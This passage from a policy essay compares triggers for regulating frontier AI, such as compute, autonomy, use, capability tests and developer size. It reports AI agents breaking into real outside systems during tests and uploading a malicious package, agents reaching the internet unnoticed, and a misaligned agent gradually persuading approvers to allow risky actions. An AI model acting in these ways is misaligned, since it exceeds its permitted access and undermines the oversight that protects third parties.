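| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses it or requests changes |
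| 4 | Approver | Works alone except when it is stuck or an action needs approval | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can only switch it off |

The essay illustrates the levels with a single agent that has the same model, tools and task at each level. The task is to write a research report on how people in the United States use generative AI. At Level 2, the user might analyze the data and leave the reading to the agent. At Level 4, the agent chooses the datasets itself and asks the user only for login details and approval of the report's format.

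Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of AI agents, along with efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. An agent's levels on all four form its "agentic profile". On this view, a thermostat that runs unattended for years would not need AI regulation, since it would rank low on the other three dimensions. A law based on such profiles would need several cut-offs, each open to dispute.

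The Knight essay suggests that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below that level. The certificate would cover a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and would lapse if any of these changed. For example, giving the agent a tool that edits databases would require a renewal. Developers update many products weekly, so even the essay's faster procedure for minor changes would keep certifiers busy.

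The essay's proposed test of an agent's autonomy level is less convincing. Evaluators first run the agent without help and place it at Level 5 if it reaches a set success rate on every task. Otherwise they add help, one level at a time, until it reaches that rate. This measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to the essay's own definition of autonomy. If a company lets an unreliable agent run unattended, the agent would receive a low level because it needs help to pass the test, even though nobody helps it in practice.

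### Autonomy in the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Almost any independence from human involvement is enough, so the phrase helps separate AI from ordinary software but doesn't rank AI systems by risk. Under Annex XIII, the Commission also considers autonomy when it designates a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. Autonomy is an awkward criterion for a model, because it depends largely on the systems that other companies build around the model.

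The Act makes better use of autonomy in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The system's use triggers the duty, and its autonomy affects how demanding the duty is. Officials don't need an exact cut-off for autonomy, and misjudging it makes oversight somewhat too strict or too loose but doesn't remove the system from the law's scope.

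### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules.

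A further ban covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five, which are the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
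- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

A single trait would be enough to bring a system under the ban, which would apply to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys it, even inside a company. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

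Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in their announcement that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and bypass restrictions to hack into computers. Lawyers could argue over whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Deceiving humans is an even broader trait, since a poker program that bluffs arguably has it.

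The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop today's frontier developers, which is why the bill also contains a pause. But the pause is temporary and applies only above 10²⁵ operations, while the ban on precursor traits is permanent and applies to systems of any size. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and mentioned possible "medical breakthroughs", but the ban on possession, read literally, could apply to a hospital running a frontier model for drug research.

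Most of these traits are abilities, and a system has them whatever it is permitted to do. A model that can automate research is covered even if its developer never lets it do so. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders's office released before the bill, went further and counted as superintelligent any system that "can easily be modified" to qualify. That wording would stop a developer from escaping the law by switching a feature off. It would also make the trigger a capability test, with the usual difficulty of proving what a model can't do.

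Another Senate bill, S. 2938, keeps compute as the trigger. According to the bill tracker Congress Docket, the bill defines superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation, but defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve.

### California's proposed cap

California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor describes as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor "without human input". Taken literally, that phrase makes the trigger narrow. If a model proposes two designs for its successor and a researcher picks one, a person has given some input, even if the model did nearly all the work.

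Casar also wants a shorter federal bill against recursive self-improvement. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, Reason reports. The bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" would cover the researcher who picks between two designs, and it might also cover an ordinary coding assistant that saves engineers a lot of time.

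Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose that a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A model finished in March could then help with research from December. This limit doesn't depend on how much a human contributes, which is much harder for an auditor to check than a date. As Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, auditors would still have to work out which uses of a model count as AI research. That would be difficult when the same engineers use one assistant for both customer software and training code.

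### Permissions and nominal approval

A system's autonomy can change after release, which complicates using it as a trigger. In the server example, the company can switch from approving each command to reading a morning summary by changing one setting. The model's developer may never know, and a user with a copy of an open-weight model can rewrite the surrounding software entirely. The duty would therefore have to fall on whoever sets the permissions, often a customer with far less expertise than the developer.

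Outsiders also have little to observe, because a website usually can't tell whether a person approved a request. Even developers can lose track of their agents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Regulators would depend on companies' own logs.

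A developer could also add a person who approves everything. If an agent asks for approval 1,500 times in an eight-hour day, its supervisor has about 19 seconds for each request. The Knight essay lists such "rubber stamping" as an open problem for Level 4 and warns that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. It also points out that an agent that needs a single click to earn money is about as risky as one that earns it alone, so a law that covered only the second would make little sense.

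European data protection regulators have faced this problem for years. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Organisations could easily avoid this restriction if a clerk's signature were enough, so EU data protection authorities advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Regulators can therefore disregard a nominal human reviewer, but they have to examine how each organisation works, usually after a complaint.

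### Task length as a number

METR's time horizon might give lawmakers a number to use in place of these judgements. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed on half of tasks. An agent with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

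The number depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. METR's curve has the form:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Those two estimates imply a *k* of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would complete about 43 percent of eight-hour tasks and 22 percent of 40-hour tasks, although the 40-hour figure extrapolates far beyond most of what METR tested. A legal limit of five hours would exempt a model that finishes a good share of much longer tasks.

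The measurements also became less precise as models outgrew the tasks. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 98 hours. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, a typical working week, nobody could have told from that result whether the law covered the model.

A fixed line would also go out of date quickly. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. If horizons doubled every four months in the earlier period, they would now double every two. A model with an eight-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in under five months, which is less time than most legislatures take to amend a law.

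A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete on its own in testing. It is a capability test, so a model gets the same result whether it runs a company's servers unattended or waits for an engineer to approve every command.

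## Do developer size and combined tests work better than any single trigger?

A law can also pick out companies instead of models or uses. SB 53 partly does this, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue face its most extensive requirements. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further by letting a company's characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI research, decide whether the law applies at all. Dean Ball had already criticised compute thresholds in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He later joined the White House science office, and Ziosi et al. list him as now working at OpenAI, which any such law would cover.

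### Risks that don't come from one model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that a developer can be dangerous in ways unrelated to any model's compute or test scores. It may guard a powerful algorithm so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds strong models. It may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent both. A rule about models would miss these failures because they don't change the models.

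Some risks come from combining models. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the agent could query the weaker model and act on its answers.

American law regulates drugs product by product, because a company's failures rarely make a pill riskier once it has left the factory. It regulates banks largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks, because AI products change constantly and need continuous protection against new attacks.

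Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers keep fine-tuning, combining and repackaging their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model must define which changes matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could instead report at regular intervals on new abilities in any of its models, and disclose major decisions between reports.

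They also warn that a trigger based on dangerous abilities gives companies a reason not to look for them. A spending trigger removes that reason, because the law applies whatever the tests find. This is an advantage while governments depend on developers for most of their evidence, but it would shrink if the law imposed heavier duties on developers whose tests found dangerous abilities.

### Checking what a company spends

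Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect legislators to adjust such a figure less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

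Large companies already have audited accounts, which give a regulator a better starting point than a developer's own count of operations. But ordinary accounts don't separate general AI research from other work, and the accounting method can determine whether the law covers a company. Suppose a developer pays its researchers $500 million a year and buys $3 billion of chips that last five years, all for covered research. If the law counts purchases when the company pays for them, spending is $3.5 billion in the first year and $500 million in the second, so the company is no longer covered. If the law spreads the cost of the chips over their life, spending is $1.1 billion every year and the company stays covered. A statute would have to choose a method and decide how to divide the cost of chips used both to serve customers and to train models.

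The sample clause also depends on a company's aims, because it counts work meant to produce models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities comparable to or better than typical human cognition. That is easy to apply to OpenAI but harder with a carmaker whose driving software has begun to answer questions.

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. So few companies are near the threshold that such a split would be conspicuous.

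### Strong models at small firms, minor models at large ones

A spending trigger misses a small firm with a strong model, and distillation and better algorithms make such firms more likely.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about subsidiaries. They accept that regulating companies may not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. They doubt that restricting possession of models would work without international cooperation, and think it would threaten personal liberty. They would instead spend heavily on protecting infrastructure. In a footnote, they also allow that a carefully drafted law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability.

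A trigger based on developer size may also impose duties for trivial products. Google, for example, trains models that suggest replies to emails, and these don't each need a catastrophe report. The law can solve this by limiting which releases require documentation. Anthropic's proposed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require a covered company to publish a safety document when it releases a model for general access that is materially more capable, in a listed category of risk, than any covered model it has deployed before. It would also require one for a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. An email tool would need no document of its own. But somebody would still have to judge what "materially" means, so this approach keeps some of the difficulty of capability tests.

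### Anthropic's combined test

The same proposal, from June 2026, combines compute with developer size. It covers companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either have more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, an earlier version, listed more criteria, including performance on evaluations. The 2026 version leaves performance out for now, but says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

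Joining conditions with "and" can only narrow a law. The compute condition leaves out companies that sell AI products without training large models, and the financial condition leaves out startups. Neither condition extends the law to a strong model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. South Korea joins its compute and use triggers with "or", which widens its law.

The financial condition mostly determines which companies Anthropic's test covers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, adjusted to 2026, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost 0.35 percent of a $1 billion research budget, so a company that meets the spending condition could easily afford to meet the compute condition.

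In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said that the bill represents the framework's proposals (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected to the compute threshold, writing in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He criticised the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. Sacks said that it was about a hundred times below the level of leading models, and that smaller firms would bear costs that rich laboratories could easily absorb (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could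 Raise Costs*).

The financial condition is the best reply to the objection that the bill would cover most of Silicon Valley. If the bill follows the framework, it will exempt a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget, however much compute the startup uses. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a Chinese business analysis, counts only five companies that the bill would cover today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That is probably too few, since Amazon and Microsoft also train large models, but it is far short of most of Silicon Valley.

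Sacks's figure for leading models is also doubtful. Four days after Sacks repeated his objection, McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the gap for those models is less than tenfold.

Sacks's complaint is stronger about what will happen eventually, because the proposal adjusts the revenue figure for inflation but not for growth in the AI market. An ordinary software company could reach $500 million in AI revenue by adding AI features to its existing products, and could train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations for a few million dollars. It would then have to produce a risk report every six months and undergo review by an outside evaluator, even though its model might be years behind the frontier. Annual review of the thresholds could fix this if the agency has the power to raise them. Legislators could also limit the rules to models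 no more than a year behind the best, a condition Brundage and colleagues include in their definition of frontier AI.

Both sides have money at stake. Huxiu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that the rules would cost established companies less than later entrants, who would have to build safety teams and reporting systems from scratch. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices it already followed. But cutting the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover Anthropic's own models that fall below California's line. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in startups. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in July he accused the company of trying to stifle competition from open-source models. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin,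 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability needs no size threshold, but it works mainly after somebody has been harmed.

Safety advocates attacked the same bill as too weak. They objected to how little the government could do to a covered company, which doesn't conflict with Sacks's complaint. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, which would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft would also override state frontier laws such as SB 53. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was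 Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replying that the draft did not include everything the company wants to see in law. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

The rival FRONTIER Act sets its scope by compute. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later substantial modifications. A startup with little revenue is therefore covered if it trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, while a very large company that stays at 9 × 10²⁵ is not. Anthropic's test would cover the large company and exempt the startup, provided the startup also spends less than $1 billion a year on research.

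### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of an unreleased model, one of several such incidents that year. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

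These incidents are the best evidence so far for regulating companies rather than individual models. All four developers would exceed any plausible spending threshold, so a law with such a threshold would have covered them before the tests began, regardless of their models' compute. In Anthropic's cases, part of the failure was in how the company set up its tests. A law can require a developer to check that its test environments are sealed without anyone first deciding which of its models are dangerous.

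Covering the developer does not guarantee that it must report such an incident. Anthropic's framework would require reports of four kinds of event:

- theft of a covered model's parameters, or malicious changes to them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

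Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or stolen parameters in the Hugging Face case, so the developer might have had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that simply escapes its test environment through a flaw may not meet that description. The draft bill's condition for blocking a model is even harder to meet, and Huxiu notes that no publicly known AI incident has met it.

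In Europe, the main question is whether the AI Act applies to testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. According to The Next Web's October report, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary laboratory work, which exposes nobody outside the company, but less sense when the work reaches somebody else's computers.

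There are two possible answers to those lawyers. One is that, under Article 2, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape.

The Commission could also look at the model's history, since its guidelines count a provider's further training of a model as work on the same model. If OpenAI made the model under test by further training one it had already released, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market. This argument fails if OpenAI pre-trained the model from scratch.

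By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Even if the Act applies, its duties only partly fit the incidents. For example, the cybersecurity duty is meant to protect a model from attackers, but in these incidents the model carried out the attack.

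### Five cases under every trigger

The table applies each trigger to the same five cases. The use column follows the AI Act's high-risk list, the autonomy column shows whether a system acts without a person approving each step, and the size column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending. The last column is Anthropic's combined test.

| Case | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ | Capability test | Use | Autonomy | Size | Combined |
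|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Unknown | Probably | Yes, but late | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Leading 2026 model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations by a large developer | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the product | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned by a hotel chain | Unclear | No | Same as the original | No | Depends on the product | No | Probably not |
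| Small hiring tool | No | No | No | Yes | If nobody reviews its decisions | No | No |
| Narrow biology model | No | No | If the test covers biology | No | No | No | No |

In the Hugging Face case, the first two cells are guesses because OpenAI has not published the model's compute. A hacking test would surely have identified the model, but the break-in happened during testing, so a duty triggered by a test result would have started too late. The autonomy trigger applies in time, provided it covers a developer's own experiments as well as products.

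California's threshold does not cover the leading model below 10²⁶ operations, although the model's developer may still have duties because of another model above the threshold. The entry in the use column is "No" because the model has no single purpose, although a hiring tool that a customer built on it would be high-risk. If a startup with a $300 million research budget had trained the same model, the entries in the size and combined columns would also be "No".

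Suppose a hotel chain with $10 billion in revenue adapts a model to answer guests' questions. The model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the chain uses another 10²² to adapt it. SB 53 is unclear about whose compute counts, and the chain's own compute is far below the EU's one-third threshold.

The capability test gives the oddest result. The chain's version of the model can probably do most of what the original could, so if the original is good at hacking, the test covers a company that only wanted to answer customers' questions. Anthropic's test avoids this by counting only revenue derived from AI. But if the law treated every booking through the chatbot as AI revenue, the chain would pass $500 million once the chatbot handled one booking in twenty.

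Only the use trigger reliably covers the hiring tool. A large developer that made the same tool would meet the size trigger, but duties about biological weapons and cyberattacks would not help a rejected applicant.

Suppose a small laboratory trains a protein model with 10²⁴ operations. Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological data would have covered it, but that order is no longer in force, and the current federal test measures only cyber ability. The developer-size trigger would miss the model even if a drug company with a $10 billion research budget had made it, because the sample clause counts only work on general models. Covering the model would require a test for biological ability or a compute threshold for biological data.

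### A cheap filter, then a test

A law can also use its triggers in sequence. Developers above a fairly low compute or spending threshold register their models and accept light duties. Outside testers then examine those models, and only developers whose models have dangerous abilities face heavy duties such as audits and restrictions on release. An agency can require tests of a model below the threshold if it has grounds for suspicion. EU law has most of these elements, including a power to designate models below the threshold, but it imposes its systemic-risk duties before anyone has tested the model.

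The market from the first section, with 200 models of which 10 are dangerous, shows what the sequence gains. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered 30 models, 8 of them dangerous. Suppose the test identifies 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that officials pick 10 of the 170 models below the threshold for testing, because of surprising benchmark scores or tips from staff, and that these 10 include one of the two dangerous models there. On average, the results are:

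| Design | Models tested | Harmless models tested | Harmless models under heavy duties | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy duties for every model above 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Test every model | 200 | 190 | 19 | 1 |
| Filter at 10²⁵, then test | 30 | 22 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus 10 called in from below | 40 | 31 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Filter at 10²⁴, then test | 90 | 80 | 8 | 1 |

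Testing every model puts 19 harmless models under heavy duties, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms among 190 harmless models. The filter removes most harmless models before the test, but it also leaves the two dangerous models below the line untested. The power to call models in recovers about half of that loss and requires 10 more tests.

The best version depends on costs. If a test costs $1 million, heavy duties waste $10 million on each harmless model, and each missed dangerous model causes an expected loss of *L* million dollars, then the total costs in millions of dollars are 52 + 2.8*L* for the filter at 10²⁵ without the power to call models in, 71 + 1.9*L* for the same filter with that power, and 170 + *L* for the lower filter. The first is cheapest if *L* is below about 21, the second if *L* is between 21 and 110, and the third if *L* is higher. An expected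 loss of $110 million corresponds to an 11 percent chance of the $1 billion loss in Anthropic's draft bill.

These results assume a good test. With the power to call models in, 9 of the 10 dangerous models reach the testers. If the test identifies only 60 percent of those, the law misses 4.6 dangerous models, more than twice as many as a law that puts heavy duties on everything above 10²⁵. The test would have to identify 89 percent for the two laws to miss the same number. Testers often fail to bring out a model's full ability, so a model that passes should keep its light duties, and testers should examine it again after major changes.

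The choice of tester also affects that error rate. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's June framework had suggested a remedy in which the government would rate evaluators and could assign highly rated ones to developers at random.

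The number of tests also has to match the number of people who can run them. The Commerce Department's CAISI had completed about 40 tests in total by May 2026. Running 200 in a year would require many more trained testers than now exist.

Officials can only call in a model they know about. They can notice a released model by its scores, but an internal one leaves no public trace. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example. Officials can learn about internal models through a spending trigger if it requires the largest developers to list every strong model they run, including those never offered to customers. The agency would also need smaller firms to give notice before releasing open-weight models.
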